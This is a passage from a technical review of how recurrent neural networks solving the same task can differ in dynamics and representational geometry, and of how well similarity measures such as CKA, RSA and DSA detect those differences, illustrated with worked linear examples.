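For a delay of $\tau = 3$, a memory with a single decaying mode needs an activity of at least $E_x = e\tau$, or about 8.2, and at that minimum $E_q = 3$. With 100 units, a strongly amplifying chain can reduce $E_x$ to about $\pi\tau/100$, or 0.09. But $E_q$ must then be at least 95, so the output is more than 30 times as sensitive to noise.

The recorded states may barely show the chain. In a chain of five units, each of which passes on ten times its own activity, the last unit accounts for 99% of the squared activity and the first for about a hundred-millionth. Linear CKA is 0.99995 between this chain and a network that stores nothing and receives the value again at the last step. Adding 0.001 to the first unit's activity would distinguish them, because it changes the chain's final output by 10.

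Qian and Pehlevan found the same mismatch in networks they optimised numerically. As they put more weight on keeping activity low, the recurrent connections used more dimensions, but the effective dimensionality of the activity remained low. The directions with the most variance were no longer those with the most influence on the output. When they also penalised sensitivity to noise, the hidden directions became more active and the activity became higher-dimensional. Whether a measure of shape can detect the chain therefore depends partly on how well the network has to withstand noise.

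Nonlinear networks behaved similarly. With a strong penalty on weights, they stored two values at separate fixed points. When training favored low activity strongly enough, the stable fixed points disappeared and the networks produced precisely timed transients instead.

Qian and Pehlevan then trained networks to reproduce one signal from the mouse motor cortex, the average activity along the choice direction. Networks with an intermediate penalty on activity best predicted the part of the response left out of training. Networks that also had to cope with noise kept their choice during unexpectedly long delays. Pushes along low-variance directions could reverse the choice, as in the networks that Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues fitted to thousands of neurons. The newer networks had only one recorded signal to match, so the agreement is evidence that a compromise between keeping activity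 low and resisting noise can produce this arrangement, though a different penalty could too.

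## Networks that agree on trained trials and diverge beyond them

Using long delays and perturbing the network's state revealed differences between memory networks that did not appear on ordinary trials. Any score computed from recordings can miss such differences, because it depends only on the recorded states.

Suppose two networks each have a memory unit $m$ and a unit $c$ that counts time steps, $c_{t+1} = c_t + 1$. The first network always keeps its memory, $m_{t+1} = m_t$. The second does the same while $c_t$ is below 20, then halves $m$ at every step. On trials of up to 20 steps their recordings are identical, so CKA is 1 and the Procrustes and DSA distances are 0. After 40 steps, $m$ in the second network has fallen to about a millionth of its initial value.

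DSA fits a rule that assigns a next step to every state, including states that never occurred. But the rule only extrapolates for states outside the recordings, and DSA fits the same rule to both counting networks.

Ordinary trained networks have no such built-in deadline, but their weights leave a similar freedom. Take a vanilla network, and suppose that its states on all trials stay at right angles to some direction $n$ of length 1. For any vector $a$,

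$$\tanh\big((W + a\,n^\top)h + W_{\text{in}}x\big) = \tanh\big(Wh + W_{\text{in}}x\big),$$

because $n^\top h = 0$. The networks with weights $W$ and $W + an^\top$ therefore follow the same path on every trial. If we push both by $\varepsilon$ along $n$, their net inputs at the next step differ by $\varepsilon a$, which could be enough to erase a memory in one of them. When the states of a 64-unit network span only ten dimensions, this freedom covers 54 × 64 = 3,456 of the 4,096 dimensions of its recurrent weight space.

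Noise helps a little because it moves the state off its usual path. But if the noise along some direction has a standard deviation of 0.1, a deviation larger than 0.4 occurs only about once in 16,000 samples.

### Two neurons after the deadline

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak gave an early demonstration in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*. Their smallest network had two neurons and followed $\dot x = -x + W\tanh(x)$. It started at (1, 0) and had to be at (0, 1) at time 10. They trained 10,000 of these networks and found solutions that behaved differently after time 10. One settled at a stable point near the target, another kept circling, and a third passed through the target and then decayed to zero.

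They also analysed a linear version, $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$, with a deadline at step 2. Two of its solutions are

$$W_{\text{turn}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71 \\ 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{fade}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.31 & -0.12 \\ 0.77 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both networks reach (0, 1) at step 2. By step 6 the first has turned to (0, −1), while the second is at (−0.14, 0.63) and shrinking. Reversing the sign of either matrix gives another solution that reaches the same state at step 2, because $(-W)^2 = W^2$.

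In the nonlinear network, some solutions formed a continuous set in weight space and others lay in separate regions. The dynamics changed qualitatively even within the continuous set, so two networks with similar weights and equally low errors could behave differently after time 10.

### Sorting networks by what they do outside the trained range

Turner and colleagues then trained 400 vanilla networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks.

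| Task | What the network has to do | Trained range | Most common types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction | Measure the gap between two pulses, then respond after an equal gap | 20–50 steps | 4 types cover 93% of networks |
| Delayed discrimination | Indicate which of two pulses was larger | Sizes 2–10, delays of up to 24 steps | 8 types cover 69% |
| Interval discrimination | Indicate which of two intervals was longer | 10–30 steps | 4 types cover 88% |

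To define the types, they ran each network without input for much longer than in training, and started new branches by adding pulses in an order the task allows. They merged trajectories that converged and compressed the result into a graph. Each node stands for a set of states with the same output and the same possible past and future, and the links show what happens with or without a pulse. Networks with the same graph belong to the same type. The number of types depends partly on how close two trajectories must come before the method merges them.

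The graphs capture differences like the one between two networks that both reproduced the trained intervals well. One network followed a nearly circular path after the first pulse, and if the second pulse was very late, it kept circling. The other used a single path to time both gaps, and that path ended in the response, so if the second pulse came too late, the network responded before receiving it.

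The researchers also tested how well activity on trained trials predicted a network's type. They measured features such as the curvature of the path, its speed at the end of an interval, and the similarity of the paths for the two gaps. They trained a classifier on 90% of the networks, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. The classifier did better than chance on all three tasks but was only partly accurate. For interval reproduction, it confused the two most common types, which behave alike in the trained intervals and differ only after the response. For interval discrimination, it distinguished networks with cycles from those without.

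We should expect this from smooth flow fields. If a path is already curving, we can partly predict where it will lead, but we can't tell from it how the network will react to a pulse it has never received. The classifier did not use CKA or DSA, so the experiment doesn't measure how well those scores would predict extrapolation.

Architecture also affected which types appeared. The most common type among GRUs on interval reproduction almost never appeared in vanilla networks, while other types occurred in vanilla networks, GRUs and LSTMs alike.

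Networks trained on context-dependent integration varied less. They all formed an approximate line attractor, and their responses to unusual inputs differed only in degree. Turner and colleagues suggest that tasks like this leave networks less freedom because they require an informative output at every step, whereas the other three tasks require one only at the end. This conjecture could help explain why flip-flop networks so often share their fixed points.

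### What makes networks more alike

The choice of task is only one influence on how much trained networks differ. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined four factors in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They use "solution degeneracy" to mean how much networks with similar training errors differ. They trained 3,400 networks across 68 conditions, with 50 networks per condition, each starting from different random weights. The tasks were the flip-flop, delayed discrimination, sine waves, and path integration, in which a network tracks its position from its speed and heading.

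They measured it in three ways. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials, or only the delay in delayed discrimination, and took the standard deviation of the 50 networks' errors. For dynamics, they averaged the DSA distances between all pairs of networks on training trials. For weights, they used

$$d(W_1, W_2) = \min_P \|W_1 - P^\top W_2 P\|_F,$$

where $P$ reorders the units.

The measure of behaviour can miss differences between networks. If one network's output is always 0.5 too high and another's is always 0.5 too low, their squared errors are equal, so the standard deviation is 0. The measure of weights can also include differences that don't affect the output. In a tanh network, we can reverse the sign of a unit together with its incoming and outgoing weights without changing the output, but the original and modified networks still differ under $d$.

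| Factor | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| Larger network | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty for high-rank or dense weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

Huang and colleagues made tasks harder mainly by adding input and output channels. In delayed discrimination they also lengthened the delay or required a second output. Networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics, which agrees with the contravariance principle of Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins that harder tasks leave fewer solutions. But the networks' weights differed more, probably in part because networks change their weights more to learn a harder task.

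*Contravariance Theory* (2026) states the principle mathematically. Under its theorems, a linear map relates minimal solutions in networks with ReLU or softplus units. But trained recurrent networks can be far from minimal. In the later study of walks through weight space, Huang and colleagues steered a 64-unit flip-flop network towards sparse weights and cut it to 11 units, and it still made no mistakes.

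To see how much of the DSA distance came from sampling, the 2024 study also compared two halves of the same network's trials. The distances between halves were on average about a tenth of those between networks, so sampling alone does not explain the differences between networks. For the flip-flop, the distance between halves fell from about 0.012 in the easiest version to 0.008 in the hardest, and it fell on the other tasks too. So some of the apparent convergence on harder tasks may come from a change in the scale of the measure.

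The most instructive factor is feature learning, which the researchers controlled with a parameter $\gamma$ that divides the network's output. A larger $\gamma$ forces the internal weights to change more, so low and high values correspond to the lazy and rich learning in the earlier comparison of intrinsic geometry. As $\gamma$ rose, the networks' dynamics on trained trials became more alike under DSA, but their errors on longer trials varied more. The average error on longer trials also rose on three of the four tasks, which suggests overfitting. Larger errors usually vary more, so the higher average may explain part of the increase in spread.

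The effect of network size also depends on $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ fixed, larger networks were more alike by all three measures, but under the usual training set-up the widest flip-flop networks learned more lazily and their dynamics became less alike. Comparisons of small and large networks can therefore be misleading about the effect of size if they don't control for the strength of feature learning.

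Huang and colleagues also used SVCCA to measure differences in shape, and those differences did not consistently follow the differences in dynamics. A researcher who used only SVCCA could reach different conclusions about which factors make networks converge.

### Training networks to be different

All of these networks came from ordinary training, which may reach only a small part of the available solutions. Qian and Pehlevan widened the search with the penalty that also produced flip-flop networks without the usual memory points. If $R_1$ holds the states of a standard network and $R_2$ those of a new one, the new network minimises

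$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r^2(R_2 \to R_1), \qquad r^2(X \to Y) = 1 - \min_M \frac{\|XM - Y\|_F^2}{\|Y\|_F^2},$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$. As for the flip-flop, they left out the directions that drive the output and trained a second penalised network to differ from both earlier ones.

The direction of prediction matters. Suppose the standard network is active along one direction with variance 1. The new network copies this activity and adds unrelated activity with variance 10 along another direction. Linear CKA between them is only 0.10, and the standard network predicts just 9% of the new network's variance. But the new network still contains the whole of the old solution and predicts the standard network's activity perfectly. A penalty on CKA could therefore reward a network for adding useless activity, while a penalty on $r^2(R_2 \to R_1)$ does not. (Qian and Pehlevan also derive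 that RSA would fall to zero. This is true if RSA correlates the two tables of distances, but the cosine version in their derivation stays at about 0.77 for three equally strong Gaussian directions.)

The same calculation shows that a network can have a CKA score of only 0.10 with another and still contain the other's complete mechanism, so a low score does not establish that the mechanism is missing.

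In context-dependent integration, all 40 standard networks formed the familiar lines of fixed points, and each network's activity predicted the others' almost perfectly. The first penalised network oscillated, and although it had unstable fixed points, it did not use them directly to store the running total. Its trajectories differed in shape between the two contexts, rather than occupying separate regions of state space as they do in a standard network, and a linear readout was worse at identifying the context than a nonlinear one.

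The other new task was to remember an angle. Standard networks held it on a ring of fixed points, which rotated towards the output when it was time to respond. The penalised network had a line of unstable fixed points, and its state rotated throughout the delay. The direction that encoded the angle rotated too, as in the cycling memory.

On all three tasks, the penalised networks differed from the standard ones in both geometry and dynamics. The DSA distances between penalised and standard networks were much larger than those among the standard networks. The difference in geometry is unsurprising, since the penalty targeted it directly. The difference in dynamics is more informative, because the networks could have reduced linear predictivity by bending their states without changing their dynamics.

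Huang and colleagues combined a similar penalty, based on DSA, with their walks through weight space. They alternated between moving a trained network away from all earlier solutions and training a new one from scratch to differ from them. This produced eight flip-flop networks with accuracy above 0.999. Some held their memories without a stable fixed point, and one had more stable points than memories. Every new network was further from all the earlier ones under DSA than independently trained networks are from one another.

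In a separate experiment, networks that had been steered away from the standard solution received 8,000 more steps of ordinary training on the standard task. The networks stayed close to where the steering had left them, so these solutions can persist under continued training.

### Longer delays, new inputs and displaced states

Whether these differences matter in practice depends on conditions that the standard trials leave out. Qian and Pehlevan varied the noise and the length of the trials. For the angle task, they also varied how much of the time before the response the network had to spend remembering. Under trained conditions, the standard networks usually did better. But in integration, the second penalised network did better than the standard ones under strong noise and still coped with longer trials. In the angle task, the first penalised network did better when both the noise and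 the memory demand were high, but much worse when the memory demand was low. They tested only one network from each round of the penalty on each task, so the results show that the solutions can behave differently but don't establish that oscillating networks generally resist noise better.

Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison of the flip-flop networks at the ends of their walks.

| Test | Result compared with the original network |
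|---|---|
| Weaker pulses | The randomly walked and DSA-steered networks lost accuracy sooner |
| Stronger pulses | Only the randomly walked network lost accuracy |
| Rarer pulses, and so longer pauses | The DSA-steered network lost accuracy first |
| Displaced states | The CKA-steered network recovered less well |

No single test revealed a weakness in all three altered networks, and the original does not always do better under new conditions. When the task was to follow an odour to its source, an altered network matched the original's reward on ordinary episodes but did better when the odour was sparse or the wind changed direction.

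It is best to increase the difficulty gradually, because if every network fails a single hard test, the result won't show where they diverge. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) uses a task in which a model tracks five objects through repeated swaps. Training covers 2 to 10 swaps, and the tests cover 11 to 19, then 20 to 40, then 40 to 80. The training error depends only on the final arrangement, so, as in the two-neuron task, models have some freedom in how they reach it.

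Displacements also need to vary in size. For example, a push of −1 flips the one-unit switch from its upper resting point, but a push of −0.9 does not. Direction matters even more in a large network. A random push of length 1 in a 64-unit network typically has a component of only about 0.125 along any given direction, so it can easily miss a direction that strongly affects the output. An analyst who knows the weights can compute the sensitive directions and push along them.

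Two networks can diverge on these tests even if they share the same mechanism. For example, two leaky memories that keep 99.9% and 99% of their value per step work in the same way. They hold 98% and 82% of their original value after 20 steps, but 82% and 13% after 200. To find out why two networks diverge, researchers can record their states during the new tests and compare the dynamics again.

The choice of measure still matters at that point. If the two counting networks from the start of the section store +1 or −1 over 40 steps, their recordings finally differ, with a mean canonical correlation of 0.87. But linear CKA is still 0.99998, because the counter accounts for nearly all the variance.

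## Linear networks, where the freedom of shape can be calculated

The networks in the last section could differ because their training trials left parts of their rules unused. But even networks that give the same output for every possible input can differ in the shape of their states, and in linear networks we can calculate how much.

### Changing the coordinates of a recurrent network

A linear recurrent network follows

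$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t,$$

where $A$ holds the recurrent weights, $B$ the input weights and $C$ the readout weights. Take any invertible matrix $T$ and build a second network with the weights $TAT^{-1}$, $TB$ and $CT^{-1}$. If both networks start at zero, the second one's state is always $Tx_t$, and its output is $CT^{-1}Tx_t = Cx_t$. The two networks are conjugate, and they also match in their inputs and outputs.

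For example, let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad T = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second network then has the weights

$$TAT^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},\quad TB = \begin{pmatrix} -3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad CT^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 3.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

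After a pulse of size 1, both networks output 2, then 1.4, 1.06 and 0.85. In the first network, both units decay from the start. In the second, the first unit starts at −3, changes sign, climbs to about 1 and then decays. If we record both networks after pulses of +1 and −1 until the activity has faded, linear CKA between them is 0.15, while CCA is 1 because $T$ is a linear map.

We can also work out how low CKA can go. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_r$ be the variances of the first network's states along their principal components. By inflating the weakest component, $T$ can bring CKA as close as we like to

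$$\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\sqrt{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_r^2}},$$

but never below it. In the example this limit is 0.10, so any CKA between 0.10 and 1 is compatible with identical behaviour.

The reverse mismatch is even easier to produce. If we keep $A$ and $B$ but change the readout to $C = (1\ \ {-1})$, the states stay the same, but the output now starts at 0 and rises before it fades. Neither CKA nor DSA can detect this change, because both compare only the states.

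### Four families of solutions

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) calculated the same freedom for two-layer linear networks, which compute $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$ and have no recurrence. The hidden layer's activity is $h = W_1 x$. Changing the weights to $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^{-1}$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, can again reshape this activity without changing the output. They derived equations for all the weights that reach the lowest possible training error and singled out four families of these solutions. In the table, $X$ contains the training inputs.

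| Family | What the weights minimise besides the training error | Hidden representation |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map, $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Unique up to rotation and reflection |
| Minimum weight norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Unique up to rotation and reflection |

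Braun and colleagues illustrated the freedom in the first two families with a network that learns where 16 items belong in a hierarchy of categories. They found weights that solve the task while the hidden layer's activity for the 16 items forms the shape of an elephant, so the similarities between the items' representations bear no relation to the hierarchy. In the minimum-representation-norm solution, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar representations. In the minimum-weight-norm solution, the representations reflect both the hierarchy and the similarities between the inputs. They call representations in the first two families task-agnostic and those in the last two task-specific.

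They then changed networks at random within a family, comparing them along the way. RSA scores that involved a least-squares network fluctuated, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores stayed constant within each minimum-norm family and between the two, but those between the two were imperfect even when the networks computed the same function.

Linear predictivity depended more on the networks' family than on their function. Least-squares networks were the best predictors of networks with a different function, because they retain information about input directions that are irrelevant to their own task. A model could therefore predict brain activity well simply because it retains a lot of information about the stimulus.

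### How errors in the weights constrain the shape

Braun and colleagues also found that random errors in the weights can push a network towards a task-specific representation. These errors increase the loss by an amount that depends on $W_1X$ and $W_2$ separately, and only the minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise that increase. Good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs don't have this effect, because they depend only on the product $W_2W_1$, which networks with different hidden representations can share.

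Suppose a network has to multiply its first input by 4 and pass on the second unchanged, and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. Two solutions are

$$W_1 = W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix},\ W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Linear CKA between their hidden layers is 0.30. Input noise harms both solutions equally. But if every weight has a small independent error of the same variance, the expected squared error of the output is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 10 for the first solution and 33 for the second. The minimum is 10, and the only other solutions that reach it are rotations and reflections of the first solution's hidden layer.

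This argument carries over to a recurrent network if we fix its output at every time step. Let each input and readout weight have a small independent error of variance $\sigma^2$. After a unit pulse, the expected squared error of the output, added up over time, is approximately

$$\sigma^2\,(E_x + E_q), \qquad E_x = \sum_t \|x_t\|^2, \qquad E_q = \sum_t \|CA^t\|^2.$$

$E_x$ is again the total activity, and $E_q$ is the sensitivity to disturbances. The first term comes from errors in the readout weights and the second from errors in the input weights. The first of the two recurrent networks above has $E_x = E_q = 6.6$, so the sum is 13.2. The second has $E_x = 19.4$ and $E_q = 44.6$, so the sum is 64.0, even though the two networks behave identically when their weights are exact.

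To find the best coordinates, write $M = T^\top T$, $G_x = \sum_t x_t x_t^\top$ and $G_q = \sum_t (CA^t)^\top CA^t$, all for the original network. After the change of coordinates,

$$E_x + E_q = \mathrm{tr}(M G_x) + \mathrm{tr}(M^{-1} G_q).$$

If $G_x$ and $G_q$ are invertible, exactly one $M$ minimises this sum. And $M$ determines all the distances between states, because $\|Tx - Tx'\|^2 = (x-x')^\top M (x-x')$. So the shape is unique up to rotation and reflection, as it is in the feedforward case. The first network already has this shape, because its $G_x$ and $G_q$ are equal. (Errors in the recurrent weights would add another term and could move the minimum.)

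At the minimum, the directions in which activity varies most also affect the output most, so CKA's emphasis on them is justified there. The networks in which low-variance directions reversed a choice or carried a memory evidently weren't at such a minimum.

Both terms are necessary because shrinking all the states lowers $E_x$ without limit, and enlarging them does the same for $E_q$. This is why Qian and Pehlevan had to fix the length of the readout vector. Otherwise, a network could reduce its activity by combining tiny input weights with huge readout weights.

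The parallel with feedforward networks does not fully extend to their delay task. The task constrains the output at only one moment, so a network can change its dynamics as well as its coordinates. In feedforward linear networks, the constraints imposed by low activity and small weights largely overlap, and robustness to noise favours both. In the recurrent task the three goals conflict, which is why small weights favoured a single mode, with the input, recurrent and readout weights all aligned to one direction, while low activity favoured a chain. In a simplified version of the model, the best chain length is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/4}\tau^{3/4}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on weights and $\tau$ is the delay, so making the penalty 10,000 times weaker makes the chain ten times longer. The geometry of a recurrent network can tell us about the pressures that shaped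 it, but only if we consider each kind of penalty and noise separately.

### What remains with nonlinear units

In a tanh network, a change of coordinates preserves the rule only if $T\tanh(z) = \tanh(Tz)$ for every $z$. Reordering the units and reversing their signs satisfy this, but stretches and most rotations don't. Albertini and Sontag proved in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993) that, under weak conditions, two continuous-time recurrent networks with the same input–output behaviour have the same weights, apart from the order and signs of the units. They gave a similar result for networks that update in steps in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*. Reordering and sign changes leave CKA at 1, so networks that meet these conditions and behave identically also have identical geometry.

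The theorem applies only to networks whose outputs match exactly for every input. The many trained networks in earlier sections that solved one task with different shapes don't contradict it, because their outputs matched only approximately, and only on the kinds of trial they were trained on. The theorem's conditions must also exclude networks with redundant units, because adding such units changes the weights without changing the behaviour.

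Redundant units restore much of the freedom. We can copy a unit with its incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights among the copies. This works in a recurrent network too, because the copies always have the same activity. Nine copies of one unit stretch the states along its direction by a factor of three. If the network originally had two uncorrelated units with equal variance, CKA between the old and new networks is 0.78, the same as between the square and the rectangle. We can also add units that receive signals from the original units but send none back. In a recurrent network such units can have their own dynamics, so they can also change DSA distances. ReLU networks have a further freedom, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

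In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) calculated how far changes that preserve a network's function can move an RSA score in feedforward networks with one hidden layer. They showed that a broad class of these changes affects the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling units' responses. The range of possible scores grows with the number of units until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on the function. In a ReLU network with enough input dimensions, RSA based on inner products can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 against any reference, including a brain recording. For $P$ stimuli, this takes at most $P(P-1)/2 - 1$ more units than the smallest network with the same function, which is 44 for ten stimuli.

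As in the linear case, minimising the weights can remove this freedom. Under conditions that Theiss and colleagues specify, the representation is then unique and doesn't change when more units are available. Each response contributes to the geometry in proportion to its role in the output.

Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then changed its weights so that its hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted labels stayed the same for the whole training set. In a separate test, they altered trained networks in three ways that preserved the function exactly: rescaling units, copying units, and adding units without outgoing weights. All three changes made the networks more vulnerable to errors in the weights, although copying did so less because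 the copies' errors partly average out. None made the networks more vulnerable to noisy inputs.

A nonlinearity can also make the output depend on the shape of the states without any penalty. *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) studied networks with $N$ units, recurrent weights $uv^\top/N$, an input vector $m$ and a readout vector $z$. The state is a combination of $m$ and $u$, so the lengths of these vectors and the angle between them determine its geometry. In a linear network, the output depends only on how $z$ and $v$ overlap with $m$ and $u$. We can therefore double $m$ and $u$ and halve $z$ and $v$ without changing the output.

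In a network with many saturating units and normally distributed weights, the recurrent signal is multiplied by an average gain

$$\left(1 + \tfrac{\pi}{2}\Delta\right)^{-1/2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the mean squared activity of the units before the nonlinearity. If $\Delta$ is 1, doubling the activity raises it to 4 and lowers the gain from 0.62 to 0.37. The size of the states now affects the output, and so does the angle between $m$ and $u$, because it too enters $\Delta$.

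Linear networks with identical outputs can still differ in how they learn later. Ger and Barak built two such networks with different vector lengths and angles. Adding noise to the inputs did not reveal the difference, but further training did, because only one network's learning stalled for a while.

### When minimal networks must align

*Contravariance Theory*, by Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi, argues that hard tasks remove most of this freedom. It compares two deep networks with either ReLU units or softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift turns the units' net inputs in one network into those in the other, for every input in the task and without merging different states. They are strongly aligned if their units match one to one, up to rescaling for ReLU.

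The first theorem assumes weak alignment at two successive layers. It concludes that every unit the task uses in the earlier layer has a counterpart in the other network. A ReLU unit counts as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its threshold and its output reaches the next layer. Such a unit puts a kink in the next layer's response at its threshold. A linear map can't remove or shift a kink, so the other network must have a unit with its threshold in the same place. The share of units that must match is at least

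$$\frac{m}{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of used units with which a network of that architecture can solve the task. The theory treats $m$ as the measure of how hard the task is.

The second theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer compared. If the earlier layers are minimal, which roughly means that they have no redundant units, alignment spreads backwards from layer to layer until the individual units match. Exceptions form a set of measure zero among all possible weights. But training doesn't pick weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it could favour the exceptions.

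The freedom to choose $T$ in a linear network doesn't contradict these theorems, because linear units have no thresholds. The theorems also don't guarantee a high CKA or RSA score, because copying a unit changes both scores without adding a new kind of response. The theory therefore separates a core geometry, which the task constrains, from the effects of such redundancies, which can dominate the raw score.

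Theiss and colleagues object that the set of solutions need not narrow if networks grow as their tasks get harder. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a model can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in a layer. They expect $m/d$ to be moderate or high in many large models, but they haven't measured it.

For the recurrent networks in this field, the ratio can be very small. Three tanh switches are enough for the three-bit flip-flop, so even if the first theorem extended to tanh units, it would guarantee a match for only 3 units in a network of 64, or about 5%. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the flip-flop networks that Qian and Pehlevan obtained by penalising similarity, which have no stable memory points.

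Recurrence raises a further problem. If we treat each time step as a layer, the first theorem applies at each step separately. Yamins and Nayebi note that a comparison over time would have to respect the fact that a recurrent network reuses the same weights, and that stability over long periods is an additional difficulty. The resting and cycling memories show why this matters. At step $t$, the map

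$$z \mapsto (z\cos 36°t,\ z\sin 36°t)$$

turns the resting memory's state into the cycling memory's state, so the two are weakly aligned at every step. But the map itself changes from step to step, because one memory rests while the other rotates. Only if a single map works at all steps do the two update rules correspond, and then only for the states that the task visits. The theorems therefore don't establish that minimal recurrent networks share their dynamics.

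### Similar decoding, different encoding

The critique by Bertram and colleagues also concerns whether individual units match. Their specialised digit classifiers kept the same CKA as ordinary ones. They distinguish decoding, which concerns how the inputs are arranged when each unit is an axis, from encoding, which concerns how the units are arranged when each input is an axis. In the matrix $X$ of recorded states, decoding compares rows and encoding compares columns.

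For example, suppose the activities of two units are unrelated signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Rotating the states by 45 degrees gives units with activities $(s_1 - s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt2$. CKA between the original and rotated states is 1, even though each unit now mixes both signals instead of specialising in one.

To compare encoding, Bertram and colleagues used a measure based on the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which matches two clouds of points by the distances within each cloud and doesn't require knowing in advance which units correspond. In the digit classifiers, similarity to the ordinary networks fell from 0.958 to 0.502 when the penalty made units specialise. This drop is unsurprising because the penalty targeted this arrangement. The differences in robustness to blur and in the paths through the network are stronger evidence that the penalty changed the mechanism.

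These classifiers also limit what contravariance can explain. They were about equally accurate, but their units were organised differently, so they must violate at least one condition of the second theorem. Their layers may have contained redundant units, or their outputs may have differed more than their similar accuracy suggests.

Bertram and colleagues found a similar insensitivity in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. With the best selection method, a subset of about 5% of the neurons scored close to the maximum on most measures when compared with the full population. They then compared subsets that covered all the kinds of response with subsets drawn from a few clusters of similar neurons. Both kinds of subset usually scored close to the maximum on RSA and CKA, and DSA was similarly insensitive. The exception was a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose accuracy in one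 dataset fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when the neurons came from only a few clusters. Two populations can therefore match in both shape and dynamics while containing different kinds of neurons.

Whether a mismatch in encoding matters depends on what happens to the individual units. The rotated and unrotated versions of a linear network compute the same outputs, and equal independent noise in every unit affects them equally. But if the first unit fails, the specialised network loses $s_1$ and still outputs $s_2$ perfectly, while the mixed network, with its readout unchanged, outputs $(s_1 + s_2)/2$ for both signals.

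## Systems built to be equivalent: where dynamical measures go wrong

For most pairs of trained networks, nobody knows how similar the dynamics really are, so researchers judge a similarity score by whether it looks plausible. They can instead test a measure on a pair known to be equivalent, because relabeling the states of one system produces a second that is conjugate to the first by construction. DSA passed a test of this kind when Ostrow and colleagues bent the ring, but it fails others because a measure of dynamics can still be affected by the shape of the network states.

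### A rescaled copy

Take a linear network of two units, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$, and multiply the first unit's activity by 10. With $T$ as the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1, the copy follows the matrix $B = TAT^{-1}$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two networks are conjugate, and both matrices have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8. But DSA allows only a rotation or reflection $C$ between them, and neither changes a matrix's Frobenius norm. The norms are 1.21 and 1.57, so

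$$\|A - CBC^{-1}\|_F \ \ge\ \big|\,\|A\|_F - \|B\|_F\,\big| = 0.36.$$

The best $C$ leaves a distance of 0.88. Replacing the 0.9 in $A$ with 1.1 gives a third network whose activity grows without limit instead of fading, yet its distance from $A$ is at most 0.2. The unstable network is therefore closer to $A$ under the rotation-only distance than $A$'s own rescaled copy is.

This calculation uses the true matrices, whereas DSA scales the coordinates to equal variance and then fits its matrices to recordings. If the second recording is the first with one unit multiplied by 10, and the fit keeps both dimensions, the scaling undoes the stretch and the distance drops to 0. If instead both units of each network receive independent noise of unit strength, the noise in the copy is not a rescaled version of the noise in the original, and a distance of 0.15 remains after the scaling. This distance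 comes from the different shapes of the two clouds of states, since the rules are still conjugate.

Comparing only the eigenvalues would give this pair a distance of 0. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* tests such a measure and finds that it poorly separates two nonlinear systems with equal eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. DSA-type measures can tell those systems apart because they are sensitive to eigenvectors, and the same sensitivity separates $A$ from $B$.

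The search for $C$ can also fail. The same paper builds pairs of symmetric matrices that differ only by a rotation, so their true distance is zero, and counts any computed distance below 0.001 as correct. One of its new search methods found the zero clearly more often than DSA's original search did, so a nonzero distance sometimes means only that the search failed to find the best $C$.

### Why the right alignment need not be a rotation

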